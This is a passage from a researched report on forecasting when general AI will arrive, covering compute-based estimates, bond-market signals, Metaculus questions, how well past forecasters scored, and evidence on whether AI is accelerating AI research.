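The date then depends on how much companies spend, how much computing a dollar buys and how quickly better software reduces the requirement. Suppose that with 2020 software, training would take 10^35 calculations, a trillion times as many as GPT-3 took. If companies can afford twice as much computing every year and software becomes 30% more efficient a year, they meet the requirement in 2049. If software efficiency triples every year instead, they meet it in 2035.

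Cotra seems to have made roughly this mistake about software. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. But she expected software to improve by about 30% a year, and he puts the true figure at about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, and later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks.

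Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late. General AI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing her date with what forecasters believe now. The figure for software is therefore much better established than the error in the date. Cotra had moved her date to 2040 by 2022. In August 2026 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that some of her forecasts from that January were already too conservative.

Correcting the software figure still leaves unknown how much computing general AI would need. The lifetime and evolution estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, which amounts to 22 years even if affordable computing doubles and software efficiency triples every year. Developers have already passed the lifetime figure without producing general AI, which counts against this lowest estimate but is little evidence for or against the others. One reader of the report put in his own numbers and got a median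 of about 2030, and critics argue that a method that can so easily produce either 2030 or 2050 isn't very informative.

Open Philanthropy's reports gave different dates for general AI. In the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter who had followed the organization's work recalls that only the Bio Anchors report had a median about 30 years away. As the commenter remembers, Davidson's base rates pointed to a much later date, and a report on the speed of AI takeoff pointed to a much earlier one.

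### Why expecting general AI might raise interest rates

Economists have looked for signs of what investors expect from AI, because investors have money at stake. AI share prices are hard to interpret because a company can make large profits from AI that never becomes general. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) instead examines real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation.

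Someone who expects to be ten times as rich in 2040 has little reason to save for 2040 and may prefer to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by then has little reason to save either. In both cases more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. In its simplest form, the theory gives

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 0.5%, no risk of catastrophe, θ at 1 and growth at 1.5%, the interest rate is 2%. If growth rises to 20%, the rate rises to 20.5%. If growth stays at 1.5% but the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10%, the rate is 12%.

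Real investors are uncertain, so the price of a long-term bond averages over many possible futures. Suppose a bond pays $100 after inflation in 30 years and would normally yield 2% a year. Investors start to think that AI might make the payment worthless by then, because everyone will either have all they want or be dead.

| Chance that the payment is worthless | Price of the bond today | Yearly yield |
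|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55 | 2.0% |
| 20% | $44 | 2.8% |
| 50% | $28 | 4.4% |
| 80% | $11 | 7.6% |

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or the market was badly wrong. The table suggests that low rates are much better evidence against near-certainty than against moderate probabilities. If investors gave AI a 20% chance of making the payment worthless, the yield would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, and ordinary economic news could hide a change that small.

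The market could also be wrong without anyone correcting it. An interest rate reflects the views of the people who control most of the money, and few of them may have thought about general AI. An investor who expects it could sell 30-year bonds short and would make a large profit if other investors came to agree. But that might take years, and if they changed their minds only when general AI arrived, the profit might come too late to be useful.

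Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". In some economic models, growth that brings new kinds of goods doesn't raise interest rates. A person might see little point in saving if the future offered only more of today's food and clothes, but might save eagerly for a medicine that hasn't been invented yet.

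### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

US government bond yields have fallen around major AI model releases, although they should rise if good news about AI raises interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, July 2026 version) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

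To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They found that if releases had no effect, changes as large as the real ones between 15 trading days before a release and 15 after it would occur only about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the many bonds tested. Over a period twice as long, the figure was 13%, which is much less convincing.

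They also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later around the same dates. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13. Leaving out any one release made little difference.

Under the simple theory, this result implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. That would be strange, because good news about AI would have made them expect a more ordinary future. Andrews and Farboodi think the assumptions behind these figures are implausible and consider other explanations.

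AI could make shareholders richer while threatening the wages of people who buy safe bonds, leading them to save more. Or the gains could go mostly to the wealthy, who save a larger share of what they have. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make the US government better able to pay its debts, so investors accept lower yields. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

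Theory alone doesn't settle whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people competing for wealth before transformative AI arrives, because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. Interest rates rise substantially in that model. A year later, he published another model in which AI progress can lower them. The type of release may matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

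Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence is reasonable, though it's odd that Nvidia's share price mostly followed its usual path around the same dates. But the falling yields undermine the original argument for long timelines. If progress towards general AI can lower interest rates, low rates don't show that investors think general AI is far away. For anyone unsure about the direction of the effect, the level of interest rates has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

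### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus. Users earn scores for accuracy instead of money, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site isn't a prediction market. Metaculus takes a median of the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. If there are 1,800 forecasts and the nth oldest gets a weight proportional to e^√n, the formula Metaculus has used, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight. A few dozen active users can therefore move the median a long way.

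Two of the platform's questions are widely quoted as forecasts of AGI. The first, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that passes four tests:

- It wins a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, by passing for human in a typed conversation.
- It does well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret.
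- It scores as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It learns to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

The second question requires more of the system, which must pass a harder Turing test with judges who try to expose it, do well on several knowledge tests, and have general robotic abilities.

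| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Middle half of the forecast for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both medians moved later during 2025, as did the forecasts of several well-known people tracked by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Those people's forecasts then moved to earlier dates in the first months of 2026. But in June 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, still eight months later than it had been in October 2025.

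By October 2026, before METR's November estimate, Metaculus forecasters gave slightly better than even odds of general AI before the end of 2030. Most of the change since the summer of 2025 came from forecasters assigning less probability to late dates. The date by which they considered arrival 75% likely moved more than five years earlier, while the 25% date moved four months later.

Some of the platform's answers are hard to reconcile. Andrews and Farboodi report that by the autumn of 2023, its users put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. Yet in August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after December 2041. In October 2026, they expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add, and only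 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. The robotics requirement probably explains much of the remaining discrepancy, since an AI could do every office job and still fail it.

Forecasts on the easier Metaculus question, when weakly general AI will arrive, have swung even more. The Decoder reported that the median moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without Metaculus declaring that it had arrived. A month later, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick thought AI had passed every test except the Atari game.

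Mollick credited the three successes to three different models, but the question requires a single system to do everything. The question also limits how many SAT exams the system may have seen in training, which outsiders can't check unless the developer publishes its training data. An AI company also gains little by training its best model to play the 1984 game that the question includes. The question could therefore stay open for years while AI takes over much of the work in an office. It could also resolve within days if a hobbyist got a model through all 24 rooms of the game.

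## Which forecasters have been right so far?

The only forecasts of general AI known to be wrong so far are those that predicted it too early, such as for 1990. We can't yet tell whether the people who now predict 2030, 2050 or never are right. Researchers therefore score forecasters on questions that already have answers, such as those about test scores and company revenue. They hope that people who did well on these also have good judgment about general AI.

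### An old finding and its mistake

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that they couldn't tell experts' predictions from anyone else's, because a little over a third of each group expected AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predicted dates were within five years of when the predictor could expect to die.

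Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

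| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working on general AI gave the earliest dates, but we can't tell from either version of the analysis who was right. According to the research on expert judgment that Armstrong and Sotala review, experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast general AI may wait decades to find out, much longer than people who forecast next year's test scores.

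### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. They made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI later achieved.

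| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score, (p − x)², is a common way to score such forecasts. Here p is the probability a forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no questions, the experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

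The experts gave each of these four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results came from the same unexpected improvement in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65, which would be a strong reason to prefer the experts on AI.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The tournament's best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

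The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

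Two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue, also did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The two simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

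The Institute also found that the most accurate participants did not share a view of the long-term future. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This result doesn't directly concern dates for general AI, but it counts against assuming that forecasters who were accurate about 2025 will also be accurate about 2100.

One open question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would favour the experts' estimate over the superforecasters' by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, that would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 / 0.91), which is very weak evidence that theirs was better.

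### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict that year's AI progress. Most of the 421 respondents came from its newsletter or from X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
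|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
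| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though not quite as good as they look in the table. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. About two thirds of the respondents answered after the announcement, so they had much less of the year's progress left to predict.

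The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They overestimated public concern and predicted only about half the actual revenue. Many of them assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. The starting figure they were given was out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

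Several well-known forecasters with early dates for general AI did well, with Cotra third, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were just as accurate as those who expected it earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's summary. The Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests, but calls naive, the inference that AI is roughly on track to reach human level in 2030 because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030. The main reason to reject this inference is that the same reasoning would show that AI is on track for the later dates, since the respondents who gave them were equally accurate.

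### How LEAP's forecasts have turned out

LEAP's panel is broader than AI Digest's readership, and its forecasts for 2026 were too low on nearly every question that has been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one of the largest misses. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

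GPT-5.2 got that score by solving five of 15 problems. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. A commenter on the Institute's post wrote that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to what AI could already solve. The forecast was still wrong, but the five-year jump in score doesn't mean that AI made five years of progress.

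Todd (2026) gives results for other questions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's own 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most expected 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
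| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters expected $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a major revision on June 12, 2026 that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The 94% that Todd reports for September therefore comes from a different test than scores from before the revision. The panel's forecast was wrong even without the later scores, because models had passed 32% by the end of 2025.

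Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend on whether they extend the trend in percentage points or in log-odds. If p is the share of problems a model solves, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and these should rise steadily if capability does. Scores went from 2% to 40.7% in 2025. Another year with the same rise in log-odds would give 96%, while the same rise in percentage points would give 79%. The log-odds method is also sensitive to the starting score, and would give only 60% if the forecaster started from o3's 24%.

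### Todd's ranking of the groups

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he thinks readers would have done well to assume that anything they predicted in six months would take six to 18 months.

The correction is larger for longer forecasts. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Only the early end of that range would justify a fast timeline.

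Todd also chose which questions to compare. Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue are reasonable measures, but they are also where AI has been moving fastest, and they tend to rise together. He does include predictions that point the other way. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. His forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

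Todd's most dramatic comparison rests on a result that mathematicians haven't confirmed. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd thinks the claim is probably right but says validation could take several years. If it is confirmed, the median forecast of about 30 years was about 28 years too long.

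Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". That is a little harsh, since events with a 7% chance do happen. The surveyed researchers' error is stronger evidence of poor forecasting because it is so large and they were forecasting their own field.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has graded its own scenario twice. It estimates how fast each quantity is moving as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule. For example, it predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but the valuation didn't reach that level until October. The rise took about six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace.

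The first grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. AI's speed-up of software research and scores on SWE-bench Verified were both well behind. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. Time horizons were either on schedule or at about two thirds of the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves counts as the prediction. There are two curves because the original graph contained an error.

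The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the predictions were averaged within each category before the categories were combined. Giving every prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August 2026, according to Todd, the Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may be because the Project no longer graded the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025. But revenue had moved far ahead of the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

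In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 90%, from about March 2027 to the spring of 2028. In its first grading, the AI Futures Project pushed the 65% dates back to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power to slow.

These projections are much less certain than the grades. Most of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and 2026 extended existing trends, and someone who expected those trends to continue for another twenty years could have made many of them. The disputed claim is that AI research will then speed itself up enormously, and a good grade for 2025 is very weak evidence for that.

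Other graded records are harder to use. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, grades eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as still open or too early to grade.

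### Are the dates for general AI too late as well?

Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores in 2022 and again in 2025. If they keep making the same mistake, their predicted dates for general AI are probably too late.

There is some evidence that forecasters are still underestimating AI progress. The panel made its very low LiveCodeBench Pro forecast two or three months after the Forecasting Research Institute published its finding about the 2022 forecasts in September 2025. The Institute also reports that in the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. In Todd's figures, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success reaches three hours in April 2026 and perhaps six by the end of the year. Even if it kept doubling at that fairly slow pace, once every eight months, it would pass eight hours in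 about April 2027.

If the panel is wrong only about the speed of progress, and AI moves twice as fast as the experts assume, every wait in their forecast should be half as long. The next table applies this to LEAP's spring 2026 forecast, without the condition that general AI arrives before 2100.

| Actual speed compared with the speed the experts assume | 20% chance by | 40% chance by | 60% chance by |
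|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| 1.5 times | 2035 | 2042 | 2052 |
| 2 times | 2033 | 2038 | 2046 |
| 3 times | 2030 | 2034 | 2039 |

The 2025 revenue forecasts give a rough idea of which row to use. Growth of 4.8-fold is 1.4 times as fast as threefold growth (log 4.8 / log 3) and 2.3 times as fast as doubling. Those forecasts came from AI Digest's respondents, who were more optimistic than LEAP's panel, so LEAP's error could be larger. But even at three times the assumed speed, the chance of general AI before the end of 2030 is about 20%. Past underestimates are a good reason to move LEAP's dates years earlier, but they don't by themselves justify a 50% chance by 2030.

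The calculation assumes that progress on benchmarks leads to general AI, which many people who forecast late dates reject. Benchmarks are well-specified tasks with answers that a computer can check, and a forecaster may expect rapid progress on such tasks but slow progress on everything else. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil, who disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal, not about how fast the scores will rise. Someone with Erdil's view would not be surprised by high scores in 2026 and would have little reason to change their forecast because of them.

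Mathematics may be a special case. Respondents to the 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054, twelve years after their combined date for machines that can do every task better than people. They apparently thought the mathematics was harder. If OpenAI's result is confirmed, either every other task is also much closer than they believed, or mathematics was unusually easy for AI. The second explanation is quite plausible because proofs can be checked step by step.

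Forecasters underestimated not only test results but also revenue and the share of work done with AI's help, both of which depend on whether people find AI useful in their jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect general AI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results mostly support him. The exception is revenue, which was twice what even a group of unusually optimistic forecasters predicted.

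The correct forecasts about GDP and employment aren't much evidence that general AI will arrive late, either. Todd, who thinks it could well arrive by 2030, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. People on both sides expected this, so being right about it doesn't support either side's dates. And because companies adopt new technology slowly, an economy that has changed little by 2026 is about as likely if general AI is four years away as if it is forty.

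How much a reader should correct for past underestimates depends on where their date comes from. Someone who relies on LEAP's date of 2050 has good reason to move it earlier, perhaps by using the row for 1.5 or 2 times the assumed speed. Someone who got a date by extending METR's time horizons has already included the fast progress that surprised the panel, so moving the date earlier would count that progress twice.

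## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecasts with the earliest dates for general AI, such as Kokotajlo's, depend on AI doing a growing share of AI research, so that progress speeds up beyond its past trend. Erdil, who forecasts much later dates, thinks the popular arguments that all remote work will be automated in much less than ten years need such a speed-up.

In this loop, a company's best model helps improve the software that trains the next one. People call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) found that they use the term very differently. Some apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to its successor's. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems can build their own successors. People who disagree about whether the loop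 has begun may therefore agree about the facts.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask about *self-sustaining acceleration* and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement". Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

### When the loop sustains itself

Ideas usually get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites evidence from a range of industries that research effort has risen while each researcher's productivity has fallen. Progress can still speed up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

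Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling lets the company do twice as much research a month on the same chips. The table shows how long later doublings take, depending on how quickly the research gets harder.

| Research each doubling needs, compared with the last | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
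| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 7 | 4 | 37 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 61 | 158 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within four years. In the bottom row, AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but progress slows, so full automation of research is not enough for an explosion.

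The table also assumes that research needs only thought. Suppose a project takes 20 days, of which researchers spend 10 waiting for experiments to run on a fixed supply of chips. If AI does the other half ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

where s is the share of the time that AI can shorten and u is the uplift on that share. With s at one half, an uplift of 20, Kokotajlo's figure for the automated coder, speeds up the project 1.9-fold, and no uplift can ever more than double its speed. The limit isn't completely rigid, because better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, and an AI with good judgment could skip the ones that are likely to fail.

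### What randomized trials found

Most measurements of AI's effect concern programming, which is only part of AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

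These developers knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer. More than half had never used Cursor, the code editor in which they mainly used AI, before the first trial. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
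|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Forecasters who quote an uplift of "1.04 to 1.2" are using the last two rows. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR (2026) thinks the true uplift was probably higher. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

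This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer keeps a fifth of their work out of the trial because AI makes it five times as fast, and AI makes the rest 1.1 times as fast. The trial would measure an uplift of 1.1, but the true figure would be 1.3. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for such differences and found a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. But it could use only the tasks and developers in the data, so it couldn't correct for the ones that were missing.

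Both trials also came before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. METR may struggle to run a similar trial on models like these, because fewer developers will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

### More code, but not as much more software

Company records cover more people for longer, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what caused a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that have been accepted) per engineer within a year. The company met its goal in the tenth month, and merged requests per engineer reached 2.31 times their earlier level.

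The typical request nearly doubled in size, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and other things at the company changed in the same months. The researchers' preferred estimate is an uplift of 1.46, based on comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month. Two other methods, which compare people who had started using AI only with people who hadn't yet, give about 1.14 and 1.18, and the higher estimate isn't statistically significant. The researchers think these two methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

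The extra code also doubled each reviewer's load. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but that measure misses flaws that take longer to appear.

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code written more than the amount of software released or used. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Autocomplete raised the number of changes they saved by 40%, and the cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

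Demirer and colleagues think human work has become the bottleneck. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If AI and human work count equally, that value gives

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

with both inputs starting at 1. Multiplying the AI input by 2.8, to match a 180% increase, raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are an assumption, and the limit would disappear once AI could do the human part as well. Until then, a company whose AI writes code three times as fast may develop better models only slightly faster.

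### Why staff surveys may be inflated

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Their average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 between two surveys seven months apart, the second in April 2026.

People may misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but it had raised it to 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. People may also report how much faster AI makes them, when what matters is how much more valuable it makes their work. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken days without it, but the chart may not matter much to the project.

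METR suspects that Anthropic's staff count the time all their AI-assisted work would have taken without AI, including work they would otherwise not have done. The samples are also small. Two of Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one that gave a figure of 4 was a Slack poll of 130 people.

Dividing 4 by 1.5 to correct for misjudged time, and by 1.5 again to correct for the difference between speed and value, gives about 1.8. That is close to the uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo assumes, but the correction for misjudged time comes from only 16 developers using much older tools.

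The growth between Anthropic's surveys is harder to attribute to exaggeration. If its staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, the true uplift also rose more than threefold. But excitement about a new model could have made them exaggerate more the second time. METR's respondents reported slower growth, from 1.3 times the value in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in its first trial had been. METR's survey also has problems, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

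### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

AI companies can measure how much of their own research AI does, but outsiders can't. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

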